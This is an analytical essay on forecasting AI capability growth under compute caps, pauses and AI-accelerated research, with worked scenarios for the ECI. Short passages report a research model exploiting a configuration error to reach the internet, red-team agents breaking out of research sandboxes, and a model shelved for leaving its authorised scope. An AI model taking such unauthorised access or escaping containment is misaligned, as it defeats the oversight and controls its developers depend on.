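A forecaster can estimate from Huawei's factories and stock of memory how many chips it will make in 2028, but estimating the capability those chips will produce is harder. A curve fitted to past scores takes only the date as input, so it gives the same forecast with or without a new law. And if the law were the first to limit training compute, the forecaster would have no measured effect from an earlier limit to reuse.

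A causal model can make up for some of that missing experience. If the forecaster knows how capability depends on compute, they only have to predict how the law will affect compute, and can then calculate the effect on capability. This assumes that the relationship estimated before the law still holds after it.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive such a relationship for METR's time horizon. They start from effective compute, which is training compute T multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If A doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the FLOP. The time horizon Y is some function of effective compute:

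Y = F(A · T)

Developers raise A by running experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A positive β means that further improvements get harder to find as A rises, and λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra experiments. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation of this form in 1995 for research in general, with researchers in place of E.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

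g_A = (λ/β) g_E

where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute.

The last step concerns F. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's total research compute and the time horizon of its models both rose in roughly straight lines on a log chart. In these equations, that requires F to be a power law, so that a 1% rise in effective compute always raises the horizon by the same percentage, γ. The horizon then grows at the rate

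g_Y = γ (g_T + (λ/β) g_E)

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g as total research compute, this becomes

g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g

Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute.

The historical lines for compute and the horizon had nearly the same slope, so assume that both double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. Halving a growth rate means taking the square root of the yearly factor, so compute and the horizon would each grow 1.8-fold a year and double every 14 months.

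That is the long-run result. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the transition, which they expect to have a half-life of months, but a forecaster judging a law after one year needs to include it. Growth in training compute slows at once, while efficiency at first keeps improving at its old rate. With λ/β at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that they cite, and λ at 1, horizon growth is 26% lower immediately, 41% lower after a year and 46% lower after two years. A smaller λ slows the adjustment, and the time needed to train and release models delays it further.

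Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues include them and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Checking whether γ is constant requires AI models that differ in training compute but not in algorithms. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families come close, because each includes models of several sizes trained in much the same way. Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise estimated horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

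They fitted lines with the same slope on a log-log chart, one for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation around the group averages (R² = 0.906). The points flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so larger models had less text relative to their size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, and R² rose to 0.949.

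Their estimate of γ is 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. They used this value to estimate that algorithms had improved 3.5-fold a year. This is close to earlier estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

The test supports the power law but doesn't cover the equation for algorithmic efficiency, which accounts for almost half of the growth when λ/β is 0.95. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families and the points still curve a little. Letting γ decline as compute grows raised R² to 0.972.

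### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

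When compute growth slows, the time horizon also grows more slowly. In this forecast, models reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the simple trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The higher threshold has the longer delay because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. If growth halved today, a milestone six months away would take a year, and one four years away would take eight. The four-year delay at 50% reliability implies a much sharper slowdown than halving. If growth slows in 2028 and the simple trend would have reached the milestone one to two years after that, growth must fall to between a fifth and a third of its old rate.

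The delays get longer if γ declines with scale and shorter if it rises. For one-week tasks, a declining γ increases the delay from two years to seven.

The forecast depends on the starting level as much as on the growth rate, and models have reportedly already passed the level it expected. With a seven-month doubling time, the length of tasks models can complete would grow from GPT-5's 3 hours to a working week in October 2027, but according to a second-hand report, GPT-6 Astra reached that level in 2026. If that is right, models would need another 14 months to reach one-month tasks even at the old pace, and would get there around the start of 2028, before much of the slowdown. The four-year delay for one-month tasks would then largely disappear, and longer tasks would be delayed instead.

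OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since. How much this changes the forecast depends on which years' spending it raised. Adding 50% to every year's compute would lift the horizon once, by about half a doubling, and leave later growth as slow as before. Extra spending concentrated around 2030 would postpone the slowdown and bring the forecast dates forward by more. Whitfill and colleagues can reply that they meant the scenario mainly as an illustration, and that their web application accepts any other compute path.

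### An acceleration without faster compute growth

One critic argues that the 2024 acceleration happened while compute kept growing at its usual pace, which is inconsistent with the formula unless γ or λ/β changed. The critic attributes the acceleration to developers finding that reinforcement learning could raise capability while using, at first, only a small part of their training compute. On this view, a similar discovery could come at any time, so capability would depend less on compute than the historical trend implies.

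Whitfill and colleagues reply that developers could expand reinforcement learning much faster than total compute only because it started out small. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold a year while total compute grew 3.3-fold, its share of the total would triple every year, rising from 5% to about 45% in two years. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the total, and the old relationship would return.

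If that reply is right, the acceleration moves the forecast earlier by a fixed amount. Two years of four-month doublings put the horizon 2.6 doublings above the seven-month trend, or about 18 months ahead of it. If the change is permanent, every future compute path produces 1.75 times as much horizon growth, and the lead keeps widening. In either case, halving compute growth halves horizon growth. The reported doubling time in late 2026 is 3.6 months, so there is no sign so far of a return to the old pace.

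### When AI does part of the research

The most serious objection is that the equation for algorithmic efficiency assumes experimental compute is the only bottleneck, which rules out runaway progress from better algorithms alone. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the forecast holds only until such progress begins.

METR's assessment of Anthropic casts doubt on this assumption. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, as METR concluded, the formula implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about three times as fast. Experimental compute would then have needed to grow almost 40-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, which is hard to believe when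 the computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and gets a factor of 2.5 to 3 for efficiency. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers would have to work faster by the square of that gain, or about four- to ninefold once she allows for uncertainty. Sustaining the pace takes an even larger speedup because ideas get harder to find, and she suggests roughly tenfold by now. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive, which is close to her figure, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

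*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers a reply that Whitfill and colleagues could use. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Under this formula, doubling progress requires 3.5 times as much labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if R&D compute also doubles. Counting the growth in R&D compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of about 80% to below 50%.

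Even access to Anthropic's internal data might not settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

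The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But further automation could increase it. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

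If AI speeds up AI research, the forecast moves earlier. Capability growth would stop depending on compute growth only if progress could keep accelerating without more compute or staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for this. Better algorithms directly make further improvements easier to find, or harder if the easy ones have already been found. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1% through these two effects combined.

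For the ECI, the condition requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers reported. At 14 points a year, 9% a point would multiply productivity by 3.3 in a year, while 15% would multiply it by 7.1. They call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the 9% is rising. The estimate dates from September 2026, before METR published its assessment. Whitfill is a co-author of the paper, which relaxes the assumption he and his colleagues had made a year earlier.

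Below that threshold, the proportional rule can hold even if AI does all the research work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency. In the extended equation of Whitfill and colleagues, labour has a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33. If AI labour replaces the human researchers in that equation, efficiency grows in the long run at 2.6 times the rate of compute instead of 0.95 times, and the horizon grows about 1.85 times as fast. Halving compute growth still halves horizon growth, because both experiments and AI labour need compute.

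Above the threshold, the formula fails, and capability could accelerate on a fixed amount of compute. Ord points out that a new system has to exist before it can help build the next, so the time each round takes limits the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that a shortage of experimental compute would weaken the feedback if AI researchers can't do much without experiments.

### A limit per run and a limit on the total

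A law could limit the compute used in any single training run, or all the compute that a developer uses for research. In the formula, a limit per run stops T from growing once developers reach it, but E can keep growing. A limit on the total eventually stops the growth of both.

In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues put training at about a tenth of total research compute, so a developer that moves compute from a capped run to experiments gains little. With λ/β at 0.95, horizon growth under a cap on compute per run settles at 49% of its old rate, and it continues because algorithms still improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, a run of 10^28 FLOP in two years would match a run today that uses about twelve times as much compute.

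The next table assumes that the limit freezes compute at its present level, compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, and λ is 1. The horizon starts at 1, and γ is set so that the horizon would double every seven months without the limit.

| Years after the limit takes effect | No limit | Limit per run | Limit on total research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
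| 5 | 380 | 18 | 2.6 |

Under a limit on total compute, developers can still run experiments with the compute they have, but each further improvement takes more experiments, so growth slows. How quickly it slows depends on λ. If λ were 0.5, the horizon would reach 3.8 after five years instead of 2.6. After one year, the horizons under the two kinds of limit differ by only about a fifth, too little to show up in METR's horizons.

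A limit on compute per run has less effect when AI drives the research. In the version where AI does all the research work, experiments and AI labour both keep growing, so the limit lowers long-run horizon growth by only 28%, compared with 51% in the original version. The horizon would still grow faster than it did before AI took over the research. A limit on total compute would bring growth towards zero, but it would have to include the compute that runs the AI researchers. The slowdown would also be gradual, with the horizon increasing 13-fold over the first five years instead of 2.6-fold. If the feedback between AI and research became self-sustaining, even a limit on total compute would not stop the acceleration.

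Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours rules that restrict R&D compute. The formula supports this conclusion whichever estimate of AI's share is right, because a limit on compute per run leaves most of a developer's research compute untouched. Restrictions on R&D compute may be harder to enforce than per-run limits, since a regulator would have to monitor thousands of small experiments instead of a few large runs.

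The effect of a compute limit also depends on how the law defines a training run. If initial training and later reinforcement learning counted as separate runs, a developer could use the full allowance for each. That would double a model's training compute and, with γ at 0.454, lengthen its time horizon by 37%.

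## A worked forecast: a pause, a slower rate and a ceiling

A causal model can estimate how a proposed law would change the growth rate, but the forecaster still doesn't know whether the law will pass or whether the model is right. The forecaster can calculate what each possibility would mean for one series on one date, then weigh them against each other. The ECI suits this because its recent trend is a straight line.

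### One year from 167

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 167. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, the record will be 181 in September 2027. If all AI development had stopped for three months and then resumed at its old pace, every later score would come three months late, and the record would be 177.5. If the pace had halved to 7 points a year, the record would be 174. The last column of the table adds a ceiling of 175, explained below.

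| Months after September 2026 | No change | Three-month pause | Pace halved | Ceiling of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170.5 | 167.0 | 168.8 | 169.8 |
| 6 | 174.0 | 170.5 | 170.5 | 171.7 |
| 9 | 177.5 | 174.0 | 172.3 | 172.8 |
| 12 | 181.0 | 177.5 | 174.0 | 173.6 |
| 24 | 195.0 | 191.5 | 181.0 | 174.8 |

The pause and the halved pace give the same score after six months. In general, a pause of length p and a pace reduced to a fraction f of its old value give the same score at time p/(1 − f). For a three-month pause and a pace reduced by a quarter, that happens after 12 months, so a forecaster could not use the score at that point to tell the two apart.

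A three-month pause lowers the forecast score by 3.5 points whenever it happens, as long as it ends before the forecast date. The effect of a slowdown depends on when it starts. If the pace doesn't halve until March 2027, the forecast score for September is 177.5, the same as with the pause.

The starting level is also uncertain. Epoch's line through earlier records stood at about 165.3 on 3 September, so Astra was 1.7 points above it. If later records fall back to the line, the forecast without an intervention is 179.3 instead of 181, a difference half as large as the effect of a three-month pause. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 instead of 167. Forecasting the gain over Astra, measured in whatever table Epoch publishes on the target date, is therefore safer than forecasting a score of 181.

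### Where the ceiling comes from

A logistic curve is awkward on the ECI because its equation multiplies growth by the current level, and the ECI's zero is arbitrary. Close to its ceiling, though, a logistic curve grows almost in proportion to the distance still to go, and that distance doesn't depend on the zero. If the record starts at 167 and rises at 14 points a year, this rule gives

y(t) = K − (K − 167) e^(−14t/(K − 167))

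where K is the ceiling and t is in years. A ceiling of 175 puts the record at 173.6 after a year, one of 200 puts it at 178.4, and one of 250 puts it at 179.9. All three curves have the same level and the same pace today.

Past scores help only a little in choosing a ceiling. If the rule had applied since September 2024 with a ceiling of 200, the frontier would have been 123 that month. This is below the 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini, which scored 136.6 that month in Epoch AI's table. A ceiling of 250 implies 133.7, which is just inside the interval. The ceilings that fit past scores therefore barely affect a one-year forecast. A low ceiling can only be right if the resistance began too recently to have affected those scores.

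The forecaster therefore has to supply the ceiling, and could base it on a law that freezes research compute. In the compute model, freezing all of a developer's research compute lets the time horizon grow only 2.6-fold in five years if it would otherwise double every seven months. That is about 6 ECI points on Ho and colleagues' conversion. If the horizon would otherwise double every four months, it grows 5.3-fold under the freeze, or about 11 points, so the record would end up between 173 and 178. A ceiling of 175 is a reasonable stand-in for such a law, although growth under the law would never quite stop.

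### The first new records

Hong reports that two newer models have since taken the top places on the ECI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Epoch changed the index's statistical model on 4 November, so the new models' scores may not be comparable with 167, but their rank is enough for a first check. A halt to all development from 3 September would have kept GPT-6 Astra on top until 3 December, so the forecast for that version of the pause is already wrong.

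The check cannot distinguish between the other scenarios, since the record rises in all of them. Even a score on the old scale would have helped little, because the forecasts for 17 November are close together. The record would have been 169.9 with no change, 169.4 with a ceiling of 175 and 168.4 with a halved pace. The new records also do not rule out a pause in training alone, because developers can release models they had finished before it began.

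A gap between records is also weak evidence of a pause, because a model can lead for months without a halt in development. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. But o1 led for just over three months, and Claude Fable 5 led for almost three, from 9 June to 3 September.

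### When the scenarios can be told apart

Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An interval of the same width around a score of 177.5 in September 2027 would run from 174.3 to 180.8, narrowly excluding both 174 and 181.

That is probably optimistic. Epoch fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, and intervals widen with distance from that score. The interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (149.6), 5.0 points for GPT-5.5 (158.7) and 6.4 points for Fable 5. A model near 180 could well have a wider one. Some models are hard to place even when they score close to GPT-5. Qwen3-Max, for example, scores 143.8 but has an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

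Waiting helps, because scores become more precise as Epoch AI collects more results. Between its earlier table and the one from September 2026, the interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8, and the interval around GPT-5.2's shrank from 8.0 to 3.4. The scores themselves moved by about a point, one down and the other up. If the pace of progress halved, scores would take seven weeks to fall that far below the original trend.

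Measurement error is only part of the problem, since some records are genuinely above the trend and others below it. Epoch's prediction interval for the next record, which allows for both, was 8.8 points wide in late August. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Suppose each record misses its scenario's line by that much, the misses are independent, a new record comes every seven weeks, and the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. The evidence then reaches two standard errors at these times:

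| Comparison | Months after September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change or a halved pace | 8 |
| No change or a three-month pause | 8 |
| Three-month pause or a halved pace | 13 |

The last comparison takes longest because the two lines cross at month six, and the records around that date are nearly useless for it.

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the old trend exactly. The LessWrong analysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for the time horizon, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Over a year, the two ends of that interval differ by 0.9 doublings, or almost four months of progress, which is more than a three-month pause would remove.

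### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, for weeks rather than months. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

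OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before restarting training.

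The next table shows the loss if each pause had stopped all progress for its full length. The calculations use assumed growth of 14 ECI points a year and a horizon that doubles every four months, and they count Anthropic's "several" weeks as four.

| Pause | Length | ECI points lost at most | Time horizon lower by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 0.5 | 8% |
| Anthropic, summer | 4 weeks (assumed) | 1.1 | 15% |
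| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 0.4 | 6% |

An 8% loss would shorten Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 55 minutes. METR's interval for that horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. With METR's factor-of-two error for each model, a forecaster would need about 160 models before the pause and 160 after it to detect this loss at two standard errors. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a one-week pause would require four times as many models.

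The companies' statements are much better evidence of these pauses than growth curves, which can't measure them. The statements give the length directly, although they can come late. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A forecaster relying on public statements would have had to treat the pause as continuing during those three weeks.

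### Why the real loss is probably smaller

None of the three pauses stopped everything. A rough formula for the real delay is

delay = length × share of progress that stops × (1 − share made up later)

If half of OpenAI's progress had stopped for 11 days and the company later recovered a third of the loss, the delay would be 3.7 days, or 0.14 ECI points. Both shares are guesses, and outsiders have no good way to estimate them. Staff can prepare data and plan experiments during a pause, which speeds up later work. Idle chip time cannot be recovered, but a company that stops one kind of training can use its chips for another.

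The fixes made to end a pause can delay progress more than the pause itself. OpenAI restricted internet access in its research environments before ending its pause. If that made its progress 3% slower, it would lose the equivalent of about 11 days over the following year. Forecasters who record only the pause's start and end dates would miss this delay.

Work can also move to other companies. Although OpenAI set ten of the 13 ECI records by reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, a pause there would not stop the frontier, because the frontier is the best score from any developer and the runner-up is usually close. Lee puts Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra, or about seven weeks of progress. If OpenAI had stopped for three months and its competitors had kept their pace, the competitors would have overtaken Astra after roughly seven weeks, and the frontier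 would have lost 2 points instead of 3.5. The pause would not have lowered the frontier on software engineering benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 already led by 167 to 164.

### A shelved model

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised. A decision like this affects the series of publicly released models but may not affect the company's internal capability.

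Suppose OpenAI's models improved internally by a steady 14 points a year, and GPT-6.1 would have come out in mid-October with a score of 168.6. Because OpenAI shelved it, the company's best public score stayed at 167 for 75 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If Astra was on the internal trend, it would have scored 169.9 on the old scale. OpenAI's measured public growth since September would then have been zero on 16 November and 14 points a year on 17 November.

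Shelving one model therefore produces a temporary gap, while release delays that kept getting longer would slow the public trend. A forecast has to state whether it is about the models the public can use or the models OpenAI's researchers can use, and it should count the shelved model as a delay only in the first case.

An internal series would help separate the two. Thezvi reported that OpenAI proposed using its base models' perplexity for pacing, and that measure could continue through a cancelled release. But base models have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which is what OpenAI stopped in August and September. A forecaster who watched only that series might see no change during either pause.

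### From scenarios to one forecast

Someone who has to plan for September 2027 needs the probability of each outcome. Estimating the chance of an intervention separately from its effect helps, because different evidence bears on each. The 2026 pauses suggest that short pauses at single companies are fairly common, but their effect is less than a point or so, so the forecaster can leave them to the error term. None of them was a three-month pause across the industry.

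The following percentages only illustrate the method. Suppose there is a 40% chance of an intervention that binds all leading developers. If it happens, there is a 25% chance that it has no measurable effect, 25% that it delays everything by three months, 37.5% that it halves the pace and 12.5% that it leads to a ceiling of 175. The cases with no intervention or no effect add up to 70%. This 70% is split between two curves, because Epoch AI found in backtests that several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the best one. A straight line gets 50% and a pace of 21 points a year gets the other 20%.

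| Scenario | Probability | ECI record in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 50% | 181 |
| Pace rises by half | 20% | 188 |
| Three-month pause | 10% | 177.5 |
| Pace halves | 15% | 174 |
| Ceiling of 175 | 5% | 173.6 |

Each scenario also needs a prediction interval. For a forecast one year ahead, combining the 2.7-point scatter of new records with the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of the pace gives a standard deviation of about 3 points. The 90% interval is 176 to 186 for the straight line alone and 172 to 190 for the whole mixture, which has a median of 180.5. The interventions barely move the median because the chance of faster growth offsets them, but the alternatives to the straight line together almost double the width of the interval.

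Forecasters should combine curves by averaging their probabilities, not their dates. The LessWrong post gives the example of someone who believes in faster-than-exponential growth and weights the quadratic curve and the power law equally. Their mean date for one-month tasks would be December 2027. If they gave even 5% to the saturating curve, which almost never reaches one-month tasks, the mean date would be undefined, but the probability of reaching such tasks by the end of 2028 would still be well defined.

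### Scoring the forecast

The mixture is worth its complexity only if it predicts better than the straight line, so the forecaster should record both forecasts at the same time, along with a scoring rule. The logarithmic score is a common choice. The forecaster divides the possible outcomes into ranges and gives each a probability, and the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the range that contains the actual outcome. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe.

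| ECI record in September 2027 | Mixture | Straight line | Penalty, mixture | Penalty, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 170 | 2% | 0.01% | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| 170–175 | 14% | 2% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 175–180 | 30% | 35% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 180–185 | 32% | 54% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 185–190 | 16% | 9% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Above 190 | 5% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 6.6 |

If the old pace continues, the mixture's expected penalty is about 0.2 higher than the straight line's. If the pace halves, it is 1.4 lower. If those are the only two possibilities, the mixture is the better forecast when the chance of a halved pace is more than about one in seven. A single outcome proves little about either method, so it makes sense to repeat the forecast every quarter and compare average penalties.

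The rule also has to cover changes to the index. Manifold's prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles the question may adjust them. Epoch's switch to a new model in November may trigger that clause, and traders who agreed about AI progress could still disagree about the adjustment. Counting points above GPT-6 Astra would remove part of the problem, and naming a few older models in advance would let the forecaster convert new points into old ones.

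Traders in that market also departed from a simple trend. In April 2026 they put the chance of a record above 170 by year-end at 73%, and the chance of one above 175 at 45%. Epoch's line through the records up to June reaches 169.8 at the end of December. The traders may have had good reasons to expect an acceleration, and comparing their score with the line's in January will show whether those reasons improved the forecast.

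### What would change the weights

A forecaster can list the evidence that would matter before any of it arrives:

| Scenario | More weight | Less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | Several records close to the line | Several records in a row on the same side of it |
| Pace rises by half | Other developers report a speed-up like Anthropic's | Records no higher than the line after six months |
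| Three-month pause | All leading developers announce a start date and a broad scope | A new record from a model trained during the supposed pause |
| Pace halves | Chip deliveries or research compute grow more slowly for several quarters | Gains return to 14 points a year while the restriction is still in force |
| Ceiling of 175 | A law freezes total research compute, and gains shrink from record to record | A record clearly above 175 |

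Each scenario's weight should change according to how well it predicted the new evidence. Suppose that in March 2027 the record is 174, on the old line. With a standard deviation of 2.7 points, a scenario that predicted 170.5 is 0.43 times as likely to produce that score as one that predicted 174. Multiplying each weight by the likelihood of the score under that scenario, then rescaling the weights to total 100%, raises the old pace from 50% to 69%. The faster pace falls from 20% to 12%, the halved pace from 15% to 9% and the pause from 10% to 6%, while the ceiling stays at about 5%.

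The predicted score for March was the same under the pause and the halved pace, so the halved pace remains 1.5 times as likely as the pause whatever the March record is. An announcement that all developers had resumed unrestricted training after three months would immediately change that ratio.
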